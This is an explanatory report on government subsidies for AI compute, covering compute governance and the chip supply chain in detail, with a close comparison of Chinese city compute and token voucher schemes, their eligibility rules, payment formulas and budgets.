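# Government subsidies for AI compute: vouchers, discounted computing, inference-chip funding and their effect on compute governance

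## What governments pay for, and what compute governance is

Government subsidies for AI compute are public payments that lower the cost of the computing power that artificial intelligence runs on. The money goes to companies and researchers that use the machines, firms that operate data centres, and firms that design chips. Cities and provinces in China give vouchers to companies that rent computing power. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union fund public machines for AI research, and the United Kingdom also invests in chip start-ups. Computing power is also one of the main tools governments use to try to regulate AI, a practice known as compute governance. Subsidies and compute governance affect the same machines, so a subsidy can help or hinder regulation.

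### Compute, training and inference

The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) defines compute as processing power that comes from chips, sits in data centres and reaches people through software. Policy writers also use the word for the chips and data centres themselves.

AI models need compute for training and inference. During training, a program processes huge amounts of text, images or other data to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Inference is the use of the trained model, such as to answer a person's question. A training run takes far more computation than a single answer, but the computation for a popular service's many answers adds up. The split between training and inference depends on whose machines one counts. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites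 an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and training.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide from the commission that advises the US Congress on China, gives the example of "unbelievable", which a model may split into "un", "believe" and "able". Developers often charge by the token, while cloud companies commonly bill for chips by the hour. A government can cut a user's costs by paying towards either bill.

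Ordinary processors are poorly suited to this work, so AI mostly runs on accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations at once. The best known are graphics processors (GPUs), first developed to draw images. Others, such as Google's TPU, do a narrower range of work. An inference chip is an accelerator designed mainly to run finished models quickly or cheaply, and it may lack some of the flexibility that training needs.

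The release price of Nvidia's leading chip rose from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, although the later chip did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Chips and computing time made up 54% to 62% of all spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI could find a breakdown. A compute subsidy therefore helps pay for the largest item in an AI developer's budget.

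### From chip design to chatbot

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, accounted for over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, but it owns no chip factory. It sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which has about 90% of the world's capacity for advanced chip fabrication. TSMC prints the circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. It then packages the processor with high-bandwidth memory, a fast and costly kind that comes mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

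Memory and packaging were the main constraints on AI chip supply in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90% of the world's supply of both, but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. If a new chip design needs the same kind of memory, its maker may be unable to get enough even with government funding.

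The finished chips go into servers, which go into data centres. One accelerator at full load draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven, and a large site holds many thousands of accelerators. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene will need $32 billion and enough electricity to serve the population of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

Ownership of the machines is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Most other organisations rent. *Compute*, a chapter in a 2025 World Bank report on digital progress, explains that renting spares them the upfront cost and the work of running the hardware, though it can become expensive for heavy use over long periods. Even OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They train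 and run models on rented machines and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests to the model and serve that company's customers, the end users.

China has a partly separate supply chain. US export controls restricted Huawei's access to TSMC, so Huawei uses other manufacturers to produce its Ascend accelerators, which made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

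A government can put money in at each stage:

| Stage | Examples of firms | What a government can pay for | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Huawei | Research grants, shares in the company, advance orders | Chip firm |
| Manufacture | TSMC, Samsung, Micron | Factory grants, tax concessions, cheap loans | Chip firm |
| Data centre | Microsoft, Oracle | Building grants, land, discounted electricity | Operator |
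| Cloud rental | Amazon, Google, Alibaba | Part of the customer's rental bill, or free time on a public machine | User |
| Access to models | OpenAI, Anthropic | Part of the customer's bill for tokens or model calls | User |

### Users, operators and chip firms

*Investments in AI Infrastructure*, a short survey by the Global Network Initiative, a coalition concerned with online rights, covers all three kinds of spending: finance for chip production, in-kind support for data centres, and public compute for researchers and small firms. In practice, the three differ in when the government pays and who bears the risk.

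A compute voucher pays part of the bill when an eligible company rents machines, so the government spends nothing if nobody rents. Free time on a public supercomputer also subsidizes researchers' computing, but the government has to buy the machine first and bears the loss if it sits idle.

Payments to operators lower the cost of supplying compute. A building grant is paid before or during construction, when demand is still uncertain, while an electricity discount lasts as long as the machines run. Some support involves no cash. The US government, for example, leases federal sites with quick access to power to data-centre builders, who must in return source a share of their semiconductors from American makers.

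Chip firms need money earliest, often years before they have anything to sell. A research grant pays for the work whether or not the chip succeeds. If the government buys shares instead, it can lose its investment but also gains if the company grows. An advance order commits the government to buy a chip only if it meets stated requirements, so the designer bears much of the technical risk. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) includes all three.

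The categories partly overlap. A public supercomputer is a subsidy to the researchers who use it and also a large order for the firm that supplies the chips. The firm that receives the money also doesn't always keep the benefit, since prices may change in response.

Total spending on AI compute subsidies is hard to establish. In *Industrial subsidies hit USD 108 billion and reshape global competition* (2026), the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, traced $108 billion of subsidies in 2024 across 15 industrial sectors, with semiconductors among the most heavily supported relative to revenue. That figure does not separate out AI compute. The OECD also found that China relies heavily on loans below market rates, Europe on grants, and Japan, Korea and the United States on tax concessions. Many measures go undisclosed, particularly below the national level, where China's compute vouchers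 are issued.

### Why governments pay

Governments usually subsidise users of compute to widen access. Academic researchers have fallen far behind companies in available compute, and Sastry and colleagues link this gap to professors leaving for industry and to a possible loss of research that checks companies' claims. The World Bank also makes an economic case, arguing that high entry costs keep smaller organisations out and that private investors cannot capture the productivity gains compute brings to other parts of the economy. It recommends targeted subsidies for researchers and small and medium-sized firms.

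Funding for chip firms is aimed more at supporting domestic industry. The UK government wants British chip companies to grow at home, after seeing too many inventions commercialised abroad. It says the alternative is to remain "dependent on technologies developed and controlled elsewhere". A country that relies on foreign-owned data centres is exposed to price rises, espionage and political interference.

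Where a city already has more machines than customers, a subsidy can also help put the idle ones to use. Idle accelerators lose value quickly. In Epoch AI's analysis of leading chips, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. Much of the cost of an empty data centre has already been spent, so a voucher that brings in a paying customer may look cheap to a government that backed the project.

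These aims can conflict. The quickest way to widen access is to buy computing time from existing cloud companies, but Sastry and colleagues point out that this can strengthen the largest providers and, for most countries, increase reliance on foreign ones. Requiring domestic chips reduces that reliance but may give researchers slower machines or less familiar software.

### Compute governance

Compute governance means using access to compute, or knowledge about who has it, to steer or regulate AI. Sastry and colleagues divide it into three functions.

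- **Visibility** is the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI. A government might require cloud companies to report very large training jobs, or keep a register of where advanced chips go. Some laws already impose duties on models trained with more than a set amount of compute.
- **Allocation** means changing which people and projects have compute, and so which AI systems get built, when and by whom.
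- **Enforcement** is the response to broken rules. A state could cut a reckless developer off from chips or cloud services. Researchers have also proposed chips with built-in limits on how many can work together, though such devices still need a good deal of research.

The case for governing chips, rather than the other ingredients of AI, rests on four properties. One is that chips are detectable, because a large cluster needs a big building, heavy cooling and a lot of electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presents a database of major sites compiled from satellite images, public permits and other open sources. Epoch AI estimates that by December 3, 2026 the database covered 46% of the AI compute in use worldwide, with a range of 30% to 79%. The rest is not necessarily hidden, since the researchers concentrate on large and recent sites. But satellite images cannot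 show what the machines are computing, so a regulator needs records from the operator or the customer to find that out.

Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it, and two users cannot have the same processing time. Data, algorithms and finished models, by contrast, are files that people can copy. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Keeping chips from crossing national borders is harder, however. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country.

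Unlike human talent, compute can be quantified. A regulator can count chips and measure their speed, and cloud companies already log their customers' use for billing. But the training organisation BlueDot Impact, citing Epoch AI, reports that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability halves about every eight months, so any fixed limit on compute allows more capable systems over time.

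Finally, few firms make the chips, so rules that apply to Nvidia, TSMC and ASML cover most of the world's supply. Competitors cannot emerge quickly, because the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

All four properties hold best for large clusters. Running one copy of a trained model may take only a few dozen chips, and anyone who obtains the model's files can run it unobserved. Compute governance is therefore better suited to overseeing the development of powerful models than to policing each use of them.

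### Subsidy as allocation

Subsidies are a form of compute allocation because they change who has compute. Sastry and colleagues say that perhaps the clearest current examples of allocation are governments investing in domestic AI supercomputers and distributing time on them. They call a policy "positive redistribution" if it gives particular countries more compute and "negative redistribution" if it gives them less, as export controls do. BlueDot Impact uses the same terms for any policy that widens or restricts access.

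A government allocates compute in this sense even if it doesn't intend to steer AI. A voucher for every small firm in a city favours small firms over large ones and that city over its neighbours. Other schemes could steer AI more deliberately. Sastry and colleagues suggest subsidising inference for defensive purposes, such as protection against cyberattacks, so that protective technology arrives before the dangers it is meant to counter. Many economists would rather give people cash than a service, because recipients can then buy what they most need. That is a reasonable objection to subsidies meant to help small firms, but a weaker one if the government wants to influence which AI systems people build.

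Sastry and colleagues expect most academic and non-profit recipients to use subsidised compute well, but argue that their projects still need oversight because public money has at times funded unjustifiably risky science. Subsidies give governments a chance to provide that oversight, since applicants have to identify themselves and the government can ask what they intend to run before it pays.

Subsidies for chip firms affect an earlier stage, the supply chain whose concentration makes compute governable. If they succeed, more companies will design accelerators and buyers will depend less on Nvidia. The subsidizing government wants that independence, but it also weakens outside control by making the supply chain less concentrated. The size of this effect depends on where the new chips are made. A start-up that has TSMC make its chips leaves the manufacturing bottleneck in place, whereas a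 separate supply chain such as Huawei's avoids it.

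## How a compute voucher works: China's city programmes

China's compute vouchers spread during a shortage of AI chips. By early 2024 at least 17 city governments had promised them to AI start-ups, according to OODA Loop's *China offers AI computing 'vouchers' to its underpowered start-ups*, a summary of a press report. The vouchers were typically worth $140,000 to $280,000, and start-ups could spend them on data-centre time to train or run language models.

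US export controls had tightened over the previous two years, so fewer advanced chips were reaching China. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance also limited rentals of the Nvidia GPUs they already owned, reserving most of them for their own teams and important clients, and cloud companies cancelled some start-ups' contracts. Vouchers could lower the price for a start-up that found machines to rent, but they didn't add any machines. Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research, said at the time that a voucher "won't help with the scarcity of the resources".

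A few cities had started earlier and on a smaller scale. In August 2023 Chengdu offered up to 10 million yuan a year in vouchers to universities, research organisations, small technology firms and companies that broker compute. Recipients could spend them at the Chengdu Intelligent Computing Centre and the National Supercomputing Chengdu Centre. OpenGov Asia's *Revolutionising AI and High Performance Computing* (2023) called the scheme the first of its kind in China. Two months later Xiamen's municipal government (厦门市人民政府) set aside the same annual sum. It offered to pay up to half the compute bills of eligible companies that spent at least 300,000 yuan a year, with a limit of 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) each.

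### A Shanghai voucher from application to payment

Shanghai has documented its vouchers in unusual detail. The city's Commission of Economy and Informatization announced the funding in July 2025 in *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (2025), a set of measures to expand the use of AI. It budgeted 600 million yuan (about $84 million) for compute vouchers, and smaller sums for vouchers that help pay for AI models and training data. The city pays up to 30% of the cost of renting AI compute. *关于组织2026年度上海市"模塑申城"工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), the commission's application notice for 2026, explains how to claim the money.

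**Eligibility.** Applicants must operate legally in Shanghai, have a good credit record and sound accounts, and use the compute to develop or apply large AI models or agents. Priority fields include self-driving cars, robotics, finance, health care, tourism and one-person start-ups. A project that already receives other city-level money cannot get a voucher.

**Supplier and contract.** The applicant rents machines from a supplier of its choice, which must be properly run, have enough capacity and have no ties to the applicant. Without the last rule, a corporate group could rent machines from its own subsidiary at an inflated price and collect the subsidy on the difference. *算力券政策申报说明*, the 2026 voucher terms from Beijing's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, rules out any direct or indirect shareholding link between the two companies and any shared directors, supervisors or executives.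 It also rules out agreements to split revenue or risk. Only the rental of AI compute counts towards the subsidy, so the applicant pays for storage, networking and security itself.

**Application.** The commission planned four application rounds for 2026. The first ran from 8 to 27 May, and later rounds open in the first month of each quarter. Companies apply online, and the district government then checks that their documents are genuine and complete. It has a week after the deadline to send its opinion to the commission.

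**Proof of use.** The applicant lists every computing job it ran on the rented machines, with the type and number of chips, the model size, the number of training tokens, and the start and end times to the second. The commission's sample form shows a company that rented 128 accelerators for 90 days, or 11,520 accelerator-days. Its five training jobs used 10,190 of those, or 88%. Applicants must bring the original computer logs to the review, where an assessor can pick any line on the form and ask for the matching record. The form is partly for calculating the subsidy, but the notice has no rule for how much a company loses for leaving rented machines idle.

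**Audit.** An accounting firm checks the contracts, ledgers and bank records, then certifies how much the company spent with each supplier on each type of chip. For most larger companies, the certified amount excludes value-added tax. The sample audit lists Nvidia's A100 and H100 alongside Huawei's Ascend 910B, which suggests the city will pay for foreign chips as well as Chinese ones.

**Payment.** The commission makes the final decision. Applicants promise to return the money if a later inspection finds that they broke the rules.

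The final steps are clearer in Beijing's E-Town, an industrial district with its own voucher. Under the district's guide for the first half of 2026, *经开区2026年上半年"算力券"办事指南* (2026), a panel of experts reviews each claim and an outside firm audits the accounts. The district then publishes the list of successful applicants so that others can object, and pays if nobody does. The guide covers compute used from January to June, but applications opened only on 31 August, so a company that rented machines in January had to wait about eight months to apply.

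### Who pays first

In Shanghai and Beijing, the user normally pays the whole bill and then claims part of it back. Both cities ask for proof of payment with the application. A start-up therefore still needs enough cash to cover the full bill, without knowing for certain how much the city will return.

Shanghai offers a partial way around this. A supplier can apply on its customers' behalf through the city's compute-scheduling platform, and GMT8 Press describes an arrangement that lets companies use the machines first and pay later. Companies in the city's designated "AI towns", clusters of AI firms with extra support, can have the town's operator apply for them.

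Shenzhen's voucher works more like a coupon. The city's Science, Technology and Innovation Bureau explains the process for users in its applicant guide, *2025年度第二批深圳市训力券申请指南* (2025). A company signs a contract with an approved supplier and sends it to the bureau, which aims to decide within 60 working days. If the bureau agrees, its approval document becomes the voucher. The company gives this to the supplier as part of the payment and pays the rest in cash.

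The supplier collects the city's share after finishing the work. *2026年度第一批深圳市训力券兑现项目申请指南* (2026), the bureau's redemption guide, requires the supplier to submit invoices, proof that the customer paid its own part, records of the computing and interim results from the model. The bureau pays up to half of the final bill, or up to 60% if the customer is a new company, but never more than the value of the voucher. The customer therefore doesn't have to pay the whole bill in advance, but the supplier has to wait for the city's share and takes some risk that the bureau will reject the claim.

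Because suppliers handle the claims, Shenzhen vets them in advance. *2025年度第二批深圳市训力券"服务机构入库"项目申请指南* (2025), the guide for suppliers, requires them to have a legal presence in the city, a telecoms licence, published prices and a system that logs how much compute each customer uses. They must also be able to provide at least 300 petaflops (300 million billion calculations a second) at the 16-bit precision common in AI, roughly the rated speed of 300 Nvidia H100s. Any number of suppliers can join, but a company that supplies compute under the scheme cannot also receive vouchers.

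### The payment formula

Most of the schemes calculate the payment in the same way:

**payment = the smaller of (rate × eligible spending) and the cap**

If approved claims add up to more than the budget, the government has to pay less than this. One way is to scale every claim down equally:

**scaled payment = payment × (budget ÷ total approved claims)**

Jiangxi province's *江西省算力券（数据券）管理办法* (2026), rules that took effect in August 2026, let a company claim up to 20% of its spending on compute, with a cap of 1 million yuan a year. A company that spends 2 million yuan can receive up to 400,000. One that spends 8 million would receive 1.6 million at 20%, but the cap limits it to 1 million. The province pays nothing on claims worth less than 10,000 yuan in a year.

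When claims exceed the budget, Jiangxi lowers the rate for that year. A small cut can reduce payments to smaller users while the largest still receive the maximum. If the province reduced the rate from 20% to 15%, the company spending 2 million yuan would get 300,000 instead of 400,000. The company spending 8 million would still get the full 1 million, because 15% of its bill is 1.2 million, which is above the cap.

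The High-tech Zone in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, offered 50 million yuan over three years, at rates from 3% to 30% and with a cap of 2 million yuan a year per recipient. If applications exceed the available money, the zone pays them in order of transaction date until it runs out, according to the *Zhengzhou Evening News* (郑州晚报, 2024). In both places the advertised rate is a maximum, so a company cannot safely budget for it.

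#### A worked example

Under the July 2025 terms, a company in Shanghai that rents 2 million yuan of eligible compute would receive 600,000 yuan at the maximum city rate of 30% and pay the other 1.4 million itself. If every recipient got the maximum rate, the 600 million yuan budget would support 2 billion yuan of rentals, enough for 1,000 companies each renting that amount.

If companies instead rented 3 billion yuan of eligible compute, their claims at 30% would total 900 million yuan. If the city scaled all claims down equally, each company would receive two-thirds of its claim. The company in the example would get 400,000 yuan, an effective rate of 20%. Shanghai's measures do not specify how the city would ration the money.

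They also set no cap per company on the ordinary compute voucher, although the vouchers for models and training data have a limit of 5 million yuan each. In principle, a company with a rental bill of 200 million yuan could claim 60 million, a tenth of the budget.

Some companies can get much more than 30%. The city and a district can together pay up to 100% of the rent for at most one year, with priority for young and small companies. If the city paid all of that, 600 million yuan would support only 600 million yuan of rentals. In an AI town, an eligible company can have its whole bill paid up to 1 million yuan, so the company in the example would receive 1 million.

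Accounts in English often give a different maximum. The Shanghai Municipal Government's official summary, *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025), mentions the 30% but omits the joint support of up to 100%. Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* reports a maximum of 80%, which doesn't appear in the measures.

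In July 2026 Shanghai also announced larger subsidies, of up to 40 million yuan, for companies that rent compute to develop and deploy industrial AI, according to Yicai Global (2026).

### Five cities compared

The terms vary widely between cities, and sometimes between a city and its own districts. A dash in the table marks a missing figure.

| City | Budget | Maximum rate | Cap per recipient | Eligible users | Supplier rules |
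|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai (2025–26) | 600 million yuan | 30%, or up to 100% for one year with district support | None on the ordinary voucher; 1 million yuan in AI towns | Organisations in the city that develop or apply large models and agents | No ties to the user; properly run, with enough capacity |
| Beijing, city voucher (2026) | – | 10% to 50%, by type of project | 300,000 to 30 million yuan | AI research institutes; software, manufacturing and technology-service firms | No ties to the user; must meet the city's compute standards |
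| Beijing, E-Town voucher (2026) | 100 million yuan a year | 30% | 20 million yuan a year | Companies and other organisations operating in the district | No ties to the user |
| Shenzhen (2025–26) | Depends on the city's annual research funds | 50%, or 60% for firms under a year old | 10 million yuan a year | Companies, universities and research institutes that spend at least 500,000 yuan a year | City approval, local presence, 300 petaflops and usage logs |
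| Chengdu, High-tech Zone | 100 million yuan | Varies by tier | 5 million yuan a year | Companies and research institutions that train AI models | – |
| Guiyang, through Guizhou province (2024) | – | – | – | Companies, universities and research institutions inside or outside the province | Compute must come from Guizhou |

Beijing has changed its terms every year. In 2024, under *算力券补贴政策申报说明* (2024), it paid up to 20% of a contract and no more than 2 million yuan a year to any company. The next year's terms, *算力券补贴申报说明* (2025), kept the rate but raised the cap to 30 million yuan, while limiting the voucher to projects with large compute bills. In 2026 the city divided the scheme into four tracks:

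- AI research institutes working on subjects such as robotics, agents and AI for science can receive 50%, up to 30 million yuan.
- Large industrial and software projects can receive 20%, up to 5 million yuan.
- Open-source projects can receive 20%, up to 1 million yuan.
- Newly registered models can receive 10%, up to 300,000 yuan.

Beijing also limits combined national, city and district support for any one contract to half the approved cost of the compute. A large project in E-Town could reach that limit by combining 30% from the district with 20% from the city. Shanghai's offer to cover the full rent for a year is far more generous, though it applies only to selected companies.

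Shenzhen raised its cap too, to 10 million yuan for companies of all sizes. *2024年度深圳市训力券申请指南* (2024) had set it at 3 million yuan a year for small and medium-sized companies and 2 million for larger ones.

Tom's Hardware reports that Chengdu has increased its funding from 10 million to 100 million yuan since 2023. Laoyaoba, a Chinese technology news site, gives the same amount for the High-tech Zone alone, so the increase may come from one district rather than the whole city.

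Guiyang has had a regulation on promoting its compute industry in force since August 2025, which the *Guiyang Evening News* (贵阳晚报, 2025) described as the first local legislation of its kind in China. The city is the hardest to compare because the published voucher figures cover all of Guizhou, the province of which it is the capital. In the first quarter of 2024, Guizhou issued 89 vouchers to 72 companies, whose compute contracts totalled 1.98 billion yuan, according to China Services Info's *Guizhou's comprehensive computing power ranks among best in China*. That is an average of more than 27 million yuan per company, far more than most start-ups could spend.

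### Why cities compete

Most of these cities want AI companies to move in, grow and stay, and their application forms reflect this. Shanghai asks whether each core member of an applicant's research team pays tax in the city. Shenzhen wants proof that the project leader and two colleagues work there full time. In 2024 Beijing made recipients promise to keep their legal entity in the city for five years, but its 2025 and 2026 forms omit this clause.

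A voucher can also bring business to local data centres and cloud companies. Shanghai's *上海市关于促进智算云产业创新发展的实施意见* (2025), a plan for cloud services built on AI compute, aims for an industry worth more than 200 billion yuan by 2027 and for more investment from leading Chinese and foreign cloud companies. If a voucher can only be spent with local suppliers, the city can support both compute buyers and those suppliers with the same money.

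Guizhou has more compute than its own companies need, so it subsidises customers elsewhere to attract their orders. A company in Shanghai, for example, can receive support from Guizhou without moving there. The provincial scheduling platform sells computing time across China and can process vouchers as part of the sale. The news site Huanqiu (环球网) reported that the province's compute sales came to 11.35 billion yuan in 2024.

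Generous terms in one city put pressure on its neighbours. In February 2025 a Shenzhen official announced vouchers of up to 60% and 10 million yuan, as part of 4.5 billion yuan for AI policies that year, according to Huanqiu's *深圳将发布人形机器人专项政策* (2025). A month later nearby Zhuhai published a draft plan, *珠海市推动人工智能与机器人产业高质量发展若干措施* (2025), with 500 million yuan for compute vouchers. It proposed the same cap and rates as Shenzhen, with 50% as the standard rate and 60% for some companies. Shenzhen gives the higher rate to new companies, whereas Zhuhai reserved it for companies that had registered an AI service or algorithm with the authorities. Hangzhou had already raised its annual voucher budget to 250 million yuan in *支持人工智能全产业链高质量发展的若干措施* (2024).

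The central government encourages this competition. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* traces the national policy to guidance that followed a meeting in December 2023. In that guidance, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, included compute vouchers in its plans for "Eastern Data, Western Computing". That programme builds large data centres in western China, where energy is plentiful, partly to serve customers in the east. The agency endorsed vouchers a year before December 2024, the date Tom's Hardware gives for their first national mention, and Chengdu was already using them.

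Central government support continued in 2026, when the industry ministry launched a campaign to provide affordable compute to small and medium-sized firms. Shanghai's data bureau cited the campaign and the 2023 guidance in *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026), which invited compute suppliers to join the city's platforms. In August 2026 Shanghai included promoting compute vouchers in its plan to encourage private investment, according to Yicai's *上海：依法依规开展算力补贴，推广发放"算力券""模型券""语料券"* (2026).

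The Foreign Policy Research Institute sees these schemes as part of an older pattern, in which China's government has often set a national priority and let provinces and cities compete to meet it with their own subsidies. This happened with steel, solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles, and heavy local spending often produced favoured local companies. Cities can try out different subsidy terms quickly this way. But a subsidy that persuades a company to move from one Chinese city to another may help the second city without adding anything to the country's AI industry.

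Vouchers are also small compared with the cost of training the most advanced general-purpose models. Beijing's largest grant is 30 million yuan, or about $4 million. The institute judges that vouchers typically suit smaller, specialised models or help start-ups pay for inference. Cities must also renew the funding each year, and the institute warns that inland and less wealthy cities may face pressure to cut programmes that do not bring quick economic returns.

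## From renting machines to buying tokens: the vouchers of 2026

A compute voucher is useful only to a company that rents machines. Most companies that use AI instead send requests to another firm's model through an API and pay for the tokens. In *Token成为地方政府招商新筹码* (2026), a critique of local AI subsidies, Huxiu (虎嗅网) argued that tokens were the main cost for most AI companies, while many governments still handed out compute vouchers that those companies couldn't use. During 2026 a growing number of provinces, cities and districts offered to pay part of companies' token costs.

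China's average daily token use rose from 100 billion in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026, according to state-media figures cited in Chen's *South China's Guangdong launches first 'token loan'* (2026). By June it had passed 500 trillion, according to industry ministry data in Sixth Tone's *Token of Trust* (2026). Much of the growth came from agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps and call a model at each one. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Token Economy Takes Shape* (2026) cites a Chinese bank's estimate that one agent task uses 10 to 100 times as many tokens as a chatbot session.

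In March 2026 China's National Data Administration adopted *ciyuan* (词元) as its word for "token", and the agency's director described tokens as "settlement units" that people can measure, price and trade. People's Daily Online's *China rolls out "token factories" to drive AI economy* (2026) compares them to the kilowatt-hours on an electricity bill. China's three large telecoms operators now sell token plans much as they sell mobile data, according to Tongji University's *Wang Hongwei* (2026). Beijing's 2030 target for its digital economy is 20 million tokens per kilowatt-hour, up from 5 million in 2025.

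Subsidies for model calls slightly predate the name "Token voucher". Beijing's E-Town district promised 100 million yuan a year in "model vouchers" under a 2024 policy. Shanghai's July 2025 measures set aside 300 million yuan to pay up to half the cost of calling other companies' models or installing them privately. Shanghai's 2026 application notice lists the same subsidy as the "model voucher (Token voucher)".

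### A discount at the moment of purchase

On 14 July 2026 E-Town opened a platform that subsidises model calls as companies make them. The district describes it as the first in China to redeem vouchers instantly across several models (*Beijing E-Town Launches Real-Time Subsidy Platform for Model Vouchers*, 2026).

Any company operating legally in the district can use the platform. The platform checks the company's credit record and other details against the district's data, so the company doesn't have to submit a file or negotiate a contract. The company then chooses from commercial and open-source models that JD Cloud, part of the online retailer JD.com, has brought together under one bill. Each time the company calls a model, the platform deducts a subsidy of up to 65% from the price, on top of a discount for collective purchasing.

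Under E-Town's older route, companies pay for model use first and claim reimbursement later. The district's model-voucher guide for the first half of 2026 covers use from 9 August 2025 to 30 June 2026, but applications opened only on 26 June. A company that called a model on the first eligible day waited more than ten months to apply. Applicants had to upload their contract, invoices, audited accounts and a usage statement with the supplier's stamp, and prove that the model was registered with China's internet regulator. Claims then went through expert review and a public notice, as with the district's compute voucher.

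The difference in cash flow is large for a small firm. With a token bill of 200,000 yuan, a company on the reimbursement route pays the full amount and may later recover up to 100,000, because the maximum rate is 50%. On the platform, at the maximum rate, it pays only 70,000.

Instant payment also leaves less time for checking. Reimbursement depends on whether a project falls in a listed field, such as health care or manufacturing, and whether others could copy its results. An automatic credit check cannot determine either. The platform's own billing records should make false invoices harder to pass off, but real calls with no useful purpose would look much like any others.

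E-Town also plans to pay its compute voucher faster. In August it announced a wider package for the "token economy", including up to 50 million yuan for operators of platforms that connect many models, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing E-Town unveils city's first token economy policy package* (2026). The district also promised 100 million yuan a year in model and token vouchers, according to Eastmoney's (东方财富网) *北京亦庄发布全市首个词元经济政策 每年发放1亿元模型、词元券* (2026). Chengdu said in September that it would start paying some vouchers without an application, according to the *Securities Times* (证券时报).

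### Jiangsu, Haizhu and Chongqing

Jiangsu, a rich coastal province north of Shanghai, introduced three vouchers in October 2026. Xu (许, 2026), in *三张补贴券为AI研发“精准加油”*, sets out what each one pays for:

- The **token voucher** covers up to 50% of spending on AI compute services, with a cap of 5 million yuan per recipient.
- The **corpus voucher** covers up to 50% of the cost of datasets for AI, with a cap of 1 million yuan.
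- The **model voucher** pays developers 30% of their research and development spending on registered AI services, up to 1 million yuan. The province ranks applicants by score and pays down the list until the money runs out.

These names can mislead. A model voucher in Shanghai or E-Town helps a company use somebody else's model, whereas Jiangsu's helps a company build its own. Jiangsu's token voucher also covers rented machines and can pay for training, so it is largely a compute voucher extended to tokens. In September, Hubei province said it would similarly add model and token services to its existing compute vouchers, Yicai reported.

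Jiangsu's cities set their own subsidy rates, up to a limit of 50%, and handle the claims. The province then refunds up to half of what the cities pay, according to Ziniu News (紫牛新闻) in *词元（Token）券来了！江苏印发支持人工智能创新发展有关实施方案* (2026). If a company spends 2 million yuan and its city pays the full 50%, the company receives 1 million yuan and the province refunds the city up to 500,000. When the cities' combined requests exceed the provincial budget, the province lowers its share and the cities cover the difference. Companies still pay in advance and then claim the subsidy with contracts, invoices and proof of use. The scheme runs until 30 June 2027.

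Few cities are likely to offer Jiangsu's maximum to many firms. Yangzhou, in Jiangsu, announced its own token voucher in July with a limit of 500,000 yuan per applicant and 10 million yuan a year in total. One recipient at Jiangsu's maximum would use half of Yangzhou's annual budget.

Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou in southern China, published eight measures in August. The largest awards, of up to 5 million yuan per project, are for new uses of large models in fields such as games, health care and finance. Another measure covers up to 50% of a company's spending on inference or on improving a model through training, up to 1.5 million yuan a year. Only companies that have registered a large model or an algorithm with the authorities qualify. Liang (梁, 2026), in *再创“广东首个”！广州海珠为AI企业量身定制Token贷款与“词元八条”*, counts more than 8,000 AI-related firms in the district, but only 53 registered models and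 482 registered algorithms. Even if each registration belonged to a different firm, at most about 7% of the firms could qualify.

The inference and training subsidy isn't new either. An earlier Haizhu rule, which Laoyaoba reproduced, had the same rate and cap. Its yearly pool of 30 million yuan would pay the maximum to only 20 companies.

Haizhu's newer support goes to token resellers, or aggregators, which connect to several models and different kinds of machines, package the output as tokens and send the customer one bill. A reseller can receive up to 4 million yuan, and so can the operator of a hub that routes requests between models. That is more than twice the yearly maximum for a company that runs or improves its own model.

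Chongqing, a southwestern city of more than 30 million people, followed in November with separate vouchers for compute, tokens and datasets. The yearly caps are 10 million, 1 million and 500,000 yuan, according to Hualong (华龙网) in *买算力最高补贴1000万元 重庆出台20条措施支持词元驱动数据产业* (2026). The city said it would pay "a certain proportion" of spending but gave no percentage. The token voucher applies to tokens companies buy during research and development, so a shop that only uses a model to answer customers may not qualify.

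The table compares these terms with those of other schemes. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Scheme | What it helps pay for | Maximum rate | Cap per recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai model (token) voucher | Calls to other firms' models, or private installation | 50% | 5 million yuan |
| E-Town, reimbursement | Calls, cloud or private installation | 50% | 5 million yuan a year |
| E-Town, instant platform | Model calls through the platform | 65% | – |
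| Haizhu | Inference and model improvement | 50% | 1.5 million yuan a year |
| Chengdu (draft) | Tokens | 30%, or 50% for small and micro firms | 2 million yuan |
| Jiangsu token voucher | AI compute services, including rented machines | 50% | 5 million yuan |
| Chongqing token voucher | Tokens for research and development | – | 1 million yuan a year |

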